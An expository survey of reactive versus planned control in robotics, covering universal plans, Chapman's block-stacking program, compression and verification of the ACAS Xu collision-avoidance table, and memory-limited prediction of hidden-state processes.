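Suppose the robot has n yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings is possible, and the readings are enough to determine the right action. The robot can then face 2ⁿ situations. If it only has to decide whether to act or wait in each one, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible policies.

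Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store these policies. A circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no inputs into one output, and there are 16 kinds of gate. In a circuit with g gates, each input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, and so can the signal that triggers the action. There are therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates.

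A robot with 20 binary sensors that chooses only between acting and waiting has 1,048,576 possible situations and 2^1,048,576 possible policies. There are fewer than 2^306,000 circuits with 10,000 gates, so almost none of the policies has a circuit that small. Most need around 31,000 gates, and with 40 sensors most need about 15 billion. Ginsberg says the number of gates grows as about 2ⁿ for n sensors, but his formula gives something closer to 2ⁿ/n, which is still exponential. Accepting roughly correct movements doesn't help, because the count already assumes only two choices.

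Ginsberg's best-known example is a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form a single stack in 9! = 362,880 orders, and there are about 4.6 million arrangements if several stacks are allowed. Nils Nilsson had built a universal plan for this task, but he gave the robot sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg found it unsurprising that a plan could be small when the sensors already supplied this information.

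He also doubted that the blocks-and-baby problem was as simple as it looked. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a person in the robot's place might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Schoppers's rules keep the number of relevant facts small by excluding the bathroom.

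The counting argument may prove too much. Like Russell and Subramanian's count of programs, it applies to planners as well as tables, because a computer that runs a planner also consists of gates. Ginsberg recognised this problem and replied that people do solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that a program might do the same as long as the environment behaves predictably. But his reply implies that the policies people want are not typical, in which case counting all possible policies doesn't show that the useful ones need large circuits.

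His conclusion was more moderate than his title, which calls universal planning "an (almost) universally bad idea". He accepted that designers could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. He also thought fixed responses suited walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than the ability to do better by thinking longer.

### Chapman's block-stacking program

Ginsberg's article criticised Pengi, a program that played a video game about a penguin without making plans. David Chapman, who had helped to write Pengi, replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that Ginsberg's counting argument applies to any computation. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible because it would need a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure. Many combinations of pixels never occur, and a visual system can group the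 others with little computation. Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have similar structure. He added that Pengi keeps some memory, so its actions don't depend only on its present sensor readings.

To show what he meant, he spent a day writing a program for a more general version of the fruitcake problem, in which the robot must copy any stack of labelled blocks. He called it Blockhead, but it is unrelated to Ned Block's machine and works in almost the opposite way. Its control circuit has only 152 gates and is connected to a simple visual system with five markers, which the circuit can move around the scene. A marker can move a set distance, jump to the next object in some direction, move to another marker's position, or land on something with a given property, such as a block labelled "e". The visual system reports what is under each marker and whether two markers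 are in the same place.

The program works as follows:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up one block, and then makes it jump right until there is nothing further right. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. It puts a second marker on a block with the same label.
3. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of that stack. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the wanted block. The robot moves the top block to the table and repeats this step.
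4. It puts the wanted block on the growing copy, whose top a fourth marker tracks. (The fifth marker stays on the table, to show where unwanted blocks can go.)
5. It moves the first marker up one block. If the marker is over empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise the program returns to step 2.

Chapman ran the program on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) possible orders, and it acts correctly in every one. It doesn't have to distinguish most of these orders, because when the robot is clearing a block, it makes no difference which blocks are in the way. Chapman says the program has no world model and doesn't need one, since almost everything in such a model would be irrelevant to the next move.

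The demonstration refutes Ginsberg's claim about fruitcake but not his theorem, which excludes memory. The positions of the markers are a form of memory, and the program also relies heavily on its visual system. Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's special sensors applies less here because the markers would be useful for many other tasks, and Chapman cites evidence that human vision has similar operations. But his program read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of from images, and Chapman had worked out the method himself. Mistakes are also recoverable in this task, because the robot can always put a block on the table and no move prevents it from succeeding later. In chess, a single bad move can lose the game, and Ginsberg noted that moving one piece by one square can change which move is best.

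### Small plans and fast plans

Schoppers (1989) responded in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* by describing universal plans as a cache, a store of results that uses extra memory to save time. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) found some common ground on this point by distinguishing plans that cover every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning.

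Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, then challenged the assumption that sensor readings are independent. In the blocks world they aren't, since a block that is on B cannot also be on C. With N blocks there are about N^N states, but his universal plans grow only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans are smaller because their rules contain variables. A rule such as "to clear a block, first remove whatever is on it" applies to every block, so the planner doesn't have to repeat it for each one.

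In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström asked when a universal plan can be both small and fast and still reach the goal from every state where this is possible. They counted a plan as small and fast if its size and its time per decision grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Either property is easy to get without the other. A full table, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions, is fast but can be exponentially large. A small program can instead run a complete planner before every move and carry out only the first action of the plan, but each decision may take exponentially long. The planner must also find the shortest plan each time. Suppose the robot only has to press a button in a room with an irrelevant lamp. A planner that doesn't look for the shortest plan might return "switch the lamp off, then press the button" when the lamp is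 on, and "switch the lamp on, then press the button" when it is off. Both plans are valid, but a robot that carries out only the first step of each will switch the lamp on and off forever.

Jonsson and Bäckström showed that, for some planning problems, a universal plan almost certainly cannot be both small and fast. Their proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. The starting state encodes the formula, some actions set its variables to true or false, and others mark its clauses as satisfied. The robot can reach the goal only if some choice of values satisfies the formula. A small, fast universal plan would therefore efficiently solve a famously hard problem, with consequences that most computer scientists think are false.

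This limits Chapman's reply, because the rules of these problems are very simple. No action has more than two preconditions, and no action undoes the effect of another. A task can therefore have plenty of structure and still have no small, fast policy. The result doesn't favour classical planners either, since the same difficulty makes them slow. Jonsson and Bäckström also report Bart Selman's result that small, fast universal plans cannot always find the shortest solution even in the blocks world. Chapman's program avoids this limit because it only has to finish the stack, however many moves it takes.

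### Compiling knowledge into circuits

Stan Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling let designers describe a robot's world and goals in logic, but did all the reasoning before the robot ran. Michael Wooldridge's 1994 survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* describes their two programs, RULER and GAPPS. RULER produces the circuit for perception, and GAPPS produces the circuit for action from a goal and rules for breaking goals into simpler ones. The finished machine contains no logical sentences, and designers can prove a limit on how long it takes to respond.

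In one of Kaelbling's examples, the designer tells RULER that a certain input is on whenever it is raining, that rain makes the ground wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer asks for an output that is on only when the ground is wet. If the robot also has a sun sensor, a suitable circuit is

wet now = raining now, or (wet before and no sun now).

This circuit needs a few gates and one bit of memory. By Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, a machine carries a piece of information if that information is true in every possible state of the world in which the machine is in its present state. The output therefore carries the information that the ground is wet, although nothing in the circuit states that rain wets the ground. The designer supplied that small world model, and the compiler used it to produce the circuit. As with the vacuum cleaner's planned table,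 if the world changes, for example because a new roof covers the ground, the designer has to compile again.

Ginsberg observed that this approach avoids his argument only by letting the perception component do any amount of processing. That component could in principle do all the planning and pass on a signal that means "take action 1 now". The action circuit would then be tiny, but the complete robot might still be large.

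### Brooks and Kirsh on using the world as a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further than Schoppers or Rosenschein and Kaelbling, who still used world models at design time. He argued that models mostly hinder a robot, and that it should use the world as its own model instead. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, divides this position into five claims. Behaviour consists of separate skills, such as walking or collecting cans, each with its own sensing and control. Engineers can build the simple skills first and add more complex ones on top. The world contains enough information to guide nearly all of these skills, so a robot can look again instead of remembering. The robot needs to sense only a small part of its surroundings to find what matters for the task. The hardest problem is arranging the skills so that the situation, together with some fixed priorities, determines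 which one is in control.

David Kirsh imagines an artificial insect that feeds on sugar and has slow predators. It has separate mechanisms for feeding, wandering, running away and stopping short. When something looms in front of it, the signal to stop overrides the others. The insect never predicts the results of its actions, though an observer might think it is choosing between goals.

Kirsh agreed that designers should find out how far this approach could go, but he disputed Brooks's suggestion that it might cover 97 per cent of human activity. For Kirsh, having a concept partly means being able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider that other things might have it too. He argued that a creature can do without concepts only where it can perceive enough cues to choose an action, and where that action won't have irreversible bad effects later. A jigsaw puzzle meets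 both conditions, because a player can see whether a piece fits, and placing a correct piece never makes the rest of the puzzle harder.

Kirsh lists five kinds of task that often fail the conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one may have to predict
- preparing for things that one cannot yet perceive
- using advice or a recipe that somebody has written from another point of view
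- solving problems such as how to make room in a full refrigerator
- creative activities such as conversation and music

Making tea involves both kinds of control. Simple mechanisms may be enough for pouring and stirring, but someone has to work out how many cups are needed and how to fit everything on the tray.

Brooks could answer that remembering and reasoning are too slow for most action. Kirsh points out that speakers choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, so some conceptual processing is fast. He admits that without measurements of how quickly particular creatures use their memories, both sides are relying on intuition. His examples also support the need for concepts better than the need for world models, which are the subject of a later theorem that people often cite against Brooks. Somebody can follow advice or recall a similar case without simulating what will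 happen next.

### Sloman on reactive and deliberative mechanisms

Sloman classifies Brooks's robots as purely reactive. In a reactive mechanism, a state that the sensors detect triggers a response immediately. The response can be internal, and one internal response can trigger another, so reactive systems can be very capable. Termites, which Sloman thinks are probably purely reactive, build nests with air conditioning and nursery chambers. A deliberative mechanism, by contrast, can construct several possible actions, compare them, and reject some before the agent acts.

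Sloman's argument that ready-made responses to every demand would take too much storage and evolutionary time also applies to trained robots. If a robot had to meet each of the 4.6 million arrangements of nine blocks once, at one a minute, training would take almost nine years. Chapman's program shows that a good set of distinctions can remove the need to handle each arrangement separately, without any deliberation. Deliberation helps most when the right action depends on many facts together and nobody has found a simple way to group the cases.

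Deliberation requires extra machinery. The agent needs a store of generalisations about its environment that are abstract enough to apply to cases it has not met. It also needs a reusable short-term memory to hold options while it compares them. Sloman speculates that deliberation evolved when a mutation copied a reactive animal's associative memory. The copy could then gradually have changed from selecting immediate reactions to predicting what would happen in hypothetical situations.

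Deliberation is also slow, so Sloman doesn't expect it to replace reaction. In his design, both run at the same time. A filter protects deliberation from minor interruptions, and a fast alarm system can redirect the whole agent in an emergency. The alarm works by simple pattern recognition, so it will sometimes make mistakes. Chapman thought that combining planning with reaction would produce something useless, because planning as researchers then understood it took so much computation and reactive systems were so short-sighted.

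### Two kinds of unpredictability

Schoppers's baby is unpredictable in a limited way. Nobody knows when it will grab a block or which one, but the designers know that blocks can move and have given the robot sensors and actions to handle this. The robot can cope with an arrangement nobody imagined, as long as its rules cover all the parts of that arrangement.

Suppose instead that the baby glues A to the top of C. The robot needs to clear C, so it lifts A, and C comes up with it. It puts both blocks on the table, senses that A is still on C, and tries again. Because the situation looks the same each time, a universal plan will repeat this forever. A classical planner with the same action descriptions would also fail, since those descriptions imply that lifting A leaves C behind. Planning at the last moment helps with new combinations of familiar facts, but it doesn't supply a fact missing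 from the model.

Designers can prepare for some of these cases by describing them broadly. For example, the robot could call for help after three failed attempts at the same action. This would deal with glue, magnets and many other problems the designers hadn't thought of, but it wouldn't get the tower built. To build it, the robot would have to discover that the two blocks now move together and look for a way to separate them.

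Chapman conceded that Pengi couldn't recognise certain kinds of new situation and didn't improve with practice, and he suggested that learning new skills might solve both problems. Ginsberg wrote that an agent must either replan when something sufficiently unexpected happens or accept permanent limits set by its original design. The glued blocks show that an agent may have to change the model it plans with as well as replan.

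## Aircraft collision avoidance: a working table and its compression

Engineers have since built a system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, that is close to one of Schoppers's universal plans. It belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family, which also includes ACAS Xa for airliners. A flight test on NASA's Ikhana drone succeeded in 2014. About once a second, ACAS Xu takes the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and a nearby intruder, finds the matching entry in a stored table, and advises the aircraft to turn or carry on. It can also advise climbing or descending, but most of the published research concerns the table for turns.

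*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes how the designers produced this table. They modelled aircraft encounters as a Markov decision process, with rewards for avoiding collisions and for not disrupting flights unnecessarily, then used dynamic programming to calculate a score for every advisory in every situation. The model allows for uncertainties such as a delay in following an advisory, according to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021).

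As with the vacuum cleaner's planned table, the designers keep the model, and the aircraft carries only the scores. Nothing on board calculates where the intruder will be in twenty seconds, although the scores already account for this.

### What the table contains

Seven variables describe an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
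- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

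The previous advisory is the table's only record of the past. It helps keep successive advisories consistent, much as one bit of memory kept the vacuum cleaner from repeating its first move. It also takes far less space than a record of earlier observations. Leaving aside the previous advisory, there are 24 million situations, so a table keyed by just two successive observations would need about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ rows.

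The table used in the compression research has 120 million states, each of which includes the previous advisory. With five scores per state, it holds 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each. Dynamic programming originally produced a table about 180 times as large, or roughly 430 GB. The designers shrank it by removing states in regions where the scores change smoothly.

Modern computers can easily hold 2.4 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) therefore aimed for less than 120 MB, which would fit on older equipment.

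A table that stored only the best advisory for each state would be much smaller, but the scores are useful when the sensors are imprecise. ACAS Xu represents uncertainty as a few possible states, each with a weight. It multiplies each state's scores by that state's weight, adds up the results for each advisory, and picks the advisory with the highest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the intruder will pass safely and a 30 per cent chance that it is on a collision course. In the safe case, "clear of conflict" scores 10 and "weak left" scores 8. In the dangerous case, they score −20 and 6. The expected scores are 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 for "clear of conflict" and 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4 for "weak left". The aircraft should turn, even though carrying on is better in the more likely case. The system can also use scores to combine the dangers from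 several intruders.

### Folding the table

Julian and Lopez's team tried two ways to compress the scores. They called the first one origami, because it folds together parts of the table that are nearly the same. It works as follows:

1. Split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories.
2. In each small table, find the lowest score across all values of the time variable. Store these minimum scores separately and subtract them from the rest.
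3. Compare what remains in each table with the others and with their mirror images. Turning left to avoid an intruder on the right mirrors turning right to avoid one on the left.
4. Where the difference between tables is below a chosen tolerance, keep a single copy for all of them.

A low tolerance left 15 distinct tables and changed the best advisory in 0.34 per cent of states, while a high tolerance left one table but changed the best advisory in 11.61 per cent. The high-tolerance version still took up 173 MB, above the target of 120 MB.

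### Replacing the table with a network

The other method was to train a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network maps the seven variables to five scores. It has about 600,000 adjustable weights, so it takes up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Simpler approximations did much worse. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen report that decision trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 per cent of states.

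Networks usually learn numerical scores by minimising squared error, but even a small error can change the advisory when two scores are close. Suppose the table gives "weak left" 10.0 and "clear of conflict" 9.8. One network outputs 10.2 and 9.6, and another outputs 9.8 and 10.0. Every score is off by 0.2, so both networks have the same squared error, but only the second changes the advisory.

The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss function, a measure of error that adds a penalty when the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates any of the others. The penalty is four times as large for the best advisory, to balance the four alternatives. The network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories with this loss function, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with ordinary squared error. Training it only to name the best advisory would have avoided the problem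 but lost the scores.

Over the whole table, the network changed the best advisory in 2.07 per cent of states. This figure looks better than those for turns because "clear of conflict" is the best advisory in most states and is easier to learn.

The researchers then simulated more than 1.5 million encounters, weighted by how likely each one is in real airspace.

| Version | Size | States with a changed advisory | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
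|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | none | 1.55 | 55.5% |
| Folded, 15 tables | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.55 | 55.5% |
| Folded, 8 tables | 493 MB | 0.36% | 1.55 | 55.6% |
| Folded, 7 tables | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.30 | 65.3% |
| Folded, 1 table | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.55 | 62.6% |
| Network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.27 | 53.1% |

The network had about 18 per cent fewer near collisions than the table it was trained to copy, and it alerted and reversed the direction of its advice less often. The version with seven folded tables also reduced near collisions, but by alerting more often.

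The likely reason is that the two systems handle measurements between the table's grid points differently. The table rounds each measurement to the nearest stored value, which gives its alert regions jagged edges. The network uses exact measurements and produces smooth regions, which sometimes extend slightly further. In one simulated encounter, both systems advised a left turn, but the network did so earlier and its aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder. The aircraft using the table turned too late, tried to switch direction and nearly collided.

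The network generalises in a limited way, since it gives good answers for measurements that were not in the table. But it has no model of how aircraft move, and the designers would have to retrain it if the encounter model changed. The simulations concentrated on near misses, and Julian and Lopez's team warn that earlier alerts could mean more unnecessary ones in a broader sample of flights.

The network took 0.32 milliseconds per calculation, about 100 times as long as a table lookup. To speed up the calculation, the researchers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and range of the time variable. Together these take up less than 3 MB.

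### Checking every case

A computer can check every entry in a finite table, but a network that accepts exact measurements has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of neural networks, points out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out faults between the cases tested. The tool instead analyses the network's internal calculations to prove statements such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network will advise a turn". In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

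Jia and Rinard kept the network small and still checked every case by rounding the measurements before the network receives them, so that only a finite number of inputs can occur. Their version had 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, or 860,672 combinations for a given previous advisory and time value. Running a large network on all of them took 0.87 seconds, whereas an existing proof tool took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network.

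Rounding makes the network behave exactly like a table whose entries are calculated when needed. The aircraft doesn't have to store the entries, and the designers can still check them all. But rounding to the table's own grid also removes the smoothness that probably made the network safer in simulation. Jia and Rinard suggest that a finer grid could preserve some of this benefit, though it would create more cases to check.

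### Working backwards from a collision

A series of advisories can lead to a collision even if each one looks sensible, because each turn changes the aircraft's position and heading, and so changes the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks in this closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least work under these conditions. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft were at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

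They started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible collisions into small groups by position, heading, speed, latest advisory and whether the aircraft were closing vertically.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded these earlier positions, ran the networks on them, and kept only those where a network would really have given the necessary advisory.
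4. They repeated steps 2 and 3. If no positions were left, the collision was impossible. If the aircraft ended up more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, Bak and Tran had found a path from normal flight to a collision.

The first attempt, with 1,267,200 groups, usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

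In one case, the advisory caused the collision. An intruder was approaching a slow drone from behind at 1,100 feet per second, but the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path. When the aircraft were about 54,500 feet apart, the networks advised a weak right turn. The drone turned back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later the two were 254 feet apart.

Random simulation would easily miss many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. The batches averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically, so most of those batches had none.

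Bak and Tran proved safety when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a system that rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The proof checks for collisions once a second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. At 964 feet per second they found another collision, even without rounding.

Some of these speeds are unrealistic. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The intruder in the case above exceeded that limit, as does nearly all of the speed range in the safety proof. But in another collision the drone was flying at only 66 knots and the intruder at 231. The advisory jumped from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction passed from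 −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which would remove the jump.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, not the original table, so their results don't show whether the compression introduced these faults or the table has them too. Their method uses only the advisory the system gives in each rounded state, so researchers could also use it on a table.

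### Exact copies and fallback tables

The official design still uses tables. The American standards body RTCA published DO-386, the standard for ACAS Xu, in December 2020 (RTCA, 2020). Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent, ED-275. In *SC 147 TOR Rev 21 Approved 2024 12 12* (2024), RTCA scheduled a revision for June 2026 that would add decision logic for flying near airports.

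*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 small networks with five tables for turns, one for each previous advisory. Each table has about 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. The networks agreed with 92 to 99 per cent of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57 to 70 per cent of the turns, much lower than the 90 to 94 per cent that the single large network achieved for turns. The difference in tables may explain part of this gap, because the networks' original table had only 120 million states in total.

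Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without any errors by using binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions with identical parts merged. Suppose an aircraft should turn if fact y is true and at least one of x and z is also true. A full table for this rule has eight rows. A diagram that starts with y, then x, then z if necessary, contains three questions. If the order is x, y, z, it contains four, because the question about y appears in two places.

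For ACAS Xu, the questions concern the binary digits of the six remaining variables. Changing the order of the questions nearly halved the size of one diagram. The finished programs take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, and the researchers checked them against every entry. The tables can be compressed without approximation because the same advisory applies across large regions of neighbouring states.

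The diagrams store only the best advisories, not the scores, so their size should be compared with the roughly 94 MB that an uncompressed table of advisories alone would take. Without scores, the system can handle only one intruder at a time and cannot weigh several possible positions as in the example above.

Another approach, proposed in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), keeps the network but adds part of the table as a fallback. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the designers divide the possible encounters into small boxes and use proof tools to find the boxes where the network might disagree with the table. The aircraft stores the table's entries for those boxes and uses the network everywhere else. The fallback tables needed at most 162 kB, but they covered only one speed for each aircraft and encounters between aircraft at the same height.

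Christensen and colleagues, mainly at the German Aerospace Center, built hybrids for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They trained the networks on every entry in the tables and held none back to test generalisation, because the aim was to memorise a known list. They then ran the networks on every entry again and stored the entries the networks got wrong.

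The networks gave the right advisory for 99.65 per cent of entries in the turning system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one. Including the fallback entries, the hybrids take about 5 MB and 234 MB. The researchers compare this with at least 4 GiB for a full ACAS X table, but their simplified systems have far fewer states. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take only about 2 MB for the turning system and 36 MB for the vertical one. The hybrids are larger because the software uses more than 200 bytes for each fallback entry, which must record its state as well as its advisory. The researchers estimate that better packing would shrink the vertical system to about 21 MB.

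A hybrid could save more at full scale, where a plain list would be much longer. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network in the complete version of ACAS Xu would have to cover about 1.2 billion states, instead of about 54,000. They expect the hybrid to be considerably larger too, and nobody has yet shown how many entries its fallback table would need.

An exact copy also reproduces any mistakes in the original. Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to check ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks. Four failed in at least one of the five tables, and the team confirmed each failure by looking up the entry in the original table.

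## Hidden states: summarising the past when memory is limited

ACAS Xu needs almost no memory because its sensors report most of what matters about an encounter. When something important is hidden, an agent has to infer it from earlier observations. A table with an entry for every possible history soon becomes too large to store, so an agent with limited memory can keep only some facts about its past.

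### The even process

The even process emits 0s and 1s, with the 1s only in runs of even length between 0s, as in 0110011110. It has two hidden states, A and B. In state A, it emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. An observer sees only the symbols and tries to predict the next one.

Suppose the observer uses a table keyed to the last k symbols. If this window contains a 0, the observer can work out the hidden state by counting the 1s since the last 0. If all k symbols are 1s, the observer doesn't know when the run started, so its length so far may be even or odd. The next symbol is a coin flip if the length is even and certain to be 1 if it is odd, but the table has only one row for both cases. A longer window makes this problem rarer but doesn't remove it, because runs of 1s have no maximum length.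 *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) states that no finite-order Markov chain, a source whose next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, can reproduce the even process.

A fair coin flip carries one bit of uncertainty. The source spends two thirds of its time in A, so even a perfect predictor is left with an average of 2/3 of a bit per symbol. The last column below shows the exact amount of uncertainty the window adds to this minimum.

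| Symbols in window | Rows | Chance that all are 1s | Extra uncertainty (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 0.126 |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.0079 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 0.00025 |

Adding two symbols to the window halves the extra uncertainty but quadruples the number of rows, so the extra uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the number of rows. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) found almost the same rate by fitting a curve in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. They estimated the extra uncertainty at 0.388 × 2^(−0.501L) bits, where L counts the symbols in the window and the predicted symbol.

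A designer could shrink the table by dropping windows that never occur, such as those containing 010. For k = 10, this leaves 232 of the 1,024 rows. Since the prediction depends only on how far back the latest 0 is, 11 rows would be enough. But shrinking the table doesn't reduce the error, because the missing information is outside the window.

An observer can do better with a much smaller memory, a single bit that records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Each 0 resets the bit to "even", and each 1 flips it. From the first 0 onwards, the bit matches the hidden state. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) uses the term "synchronizing word" for a string that reveals the hidden state with certainty, and here the single symbol 0 is one. The observer never loses track afterwards, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state.

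### Grouping histories by their futures

The histories 0110 and 011 both leave the source in state A, so they have the same possible continuations with the same probabilities. An observer can treat them alike without making worse predictions. The history 01 has to stay separate because a 1 must follow it.

James Crutchfield and Karl Young built a general theory on this idea in 1989, and Crutchfield later developed it with Cosma Shalizi. They put two histories in the same group, or causal state, if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. *The Elusive Present* (2015) describes causal states as the minimal sufficient statistic of the past, the smallest summary that preserves everything useful for prediction. The summary is sufficient because all histories in a group give the same probabilities, so knowing the group is enough to predict as well as the full history allows.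 It is minimal because merging two groups would mean using one prediction for histories that give different probabilities, and that prediction would be wrong for at least one group.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, is a similar result about machines that accept or reject strings. Two strings belong to the same group if adding the same ending to both always gets both accepted or both rejected. The number of groups equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine for the task. Causal states group pasts in a similar way, but use the probabilities of what comes next instead of acceptance and rejection.

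Even a simple source can have infinitely many causal states. Crutchfield and Feldman describe one with three hidden states:

- A always emits a 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance.
- B either emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to C, with equal chance.
- C always emits a 0, then moves to A or B with equal chance.

After a 1, the observer knows that the source is in C. After n further 0s, the chance that it is in B is n/(n + 1), so the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is n/(2(n + 1)). This gives 1/4 after one 0, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three. Every value of n gives a different prediction, so no finite list of groups can give exact predictions. An observer with a counter and the formula can still calculate the right prediction for any n.

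A short table nevertheless works very well for this source. In Crutchfield and Feldman's fitted curves, the extra uncertainty with nine past symbols is about 0.000004 bits, compared with 0.012 for the even process, though they warn that the curve for the three-state source is only a rough fit. Long runs of 0s are uncommon, and the predictions after them are nearly identical. The number of states needed for perfect prediction is therefore a poor guide to how large a good approximation must be.

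### Belief states

The three-state source also shows that generating a sequence can take fewer states than predicting it. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) explains that an observer who uses such a small generator as a model must keep a probability for each hidden state, given the history, rather than work with one state at a time. This set of probabilities is a belief state.

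Write b(s) for the present belief that the hidden state is s, and P(x, s′ | s) for the chance that the source emits x and moves from s to s′. After seeing x, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × P(x, s′ | s) / P(x),

where the sum runs over all present states s, and P(x) is the total chance of seeing x under the old belief. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For the even process, the belief before any observation is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The source may have started in A and moved to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or started in B and moved to A, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The new belief is therefore 1/2 for each state. A second 1 brings it back to 2/3 and 1/3, which is one of only four beliefs that ever occur.

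| History | Belief in A | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No 0 yet, even number of 1s (or none) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No 0 yet, odd number of 1s | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Even number of 1s since the last 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Odd number of 1s since the last 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belief states refer to hidden states. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative, the predictive state representation, which summarises the past entirely as probabilities of future observations. For the even process, the only number needed is p, the chance that the next symbol is 0. It becomes 1/2 after a 0 and (1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)) after a 1. If p starts at 1/3, a run of 1s makes it alternate between 1/4 and 1/3, as in the table. The two summaries contain the same information here, because the belief in A is always 2p.

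### A corridor with a cue

An agent that acts has to include its actions in the update, so P(x, s′ | s) becomes P(x, s′ | s, a). For example, a robot passes a lamp on its left or right, walks ten steps along a featureless corridor and reaches a junction, where a prize lies on the same side as the lamp. With a table keyed to the current observation, there is only one entry for the junction, so the robot finds the prize only half the time. A table keyed to recent observations works if its window reaches back to the lamp, but fails if the corridor is too long for that window. One bit of memory that records the lamp's side is enough for a corridor of any length.

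The robot might also use the corridor as memory. If it walks along the wall on the lamp's side and can sense which wall is next to it, its observation at the junction is enough to identify the lamp's side. This is close to Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model, though the robot has to position itself so that the information stays available.

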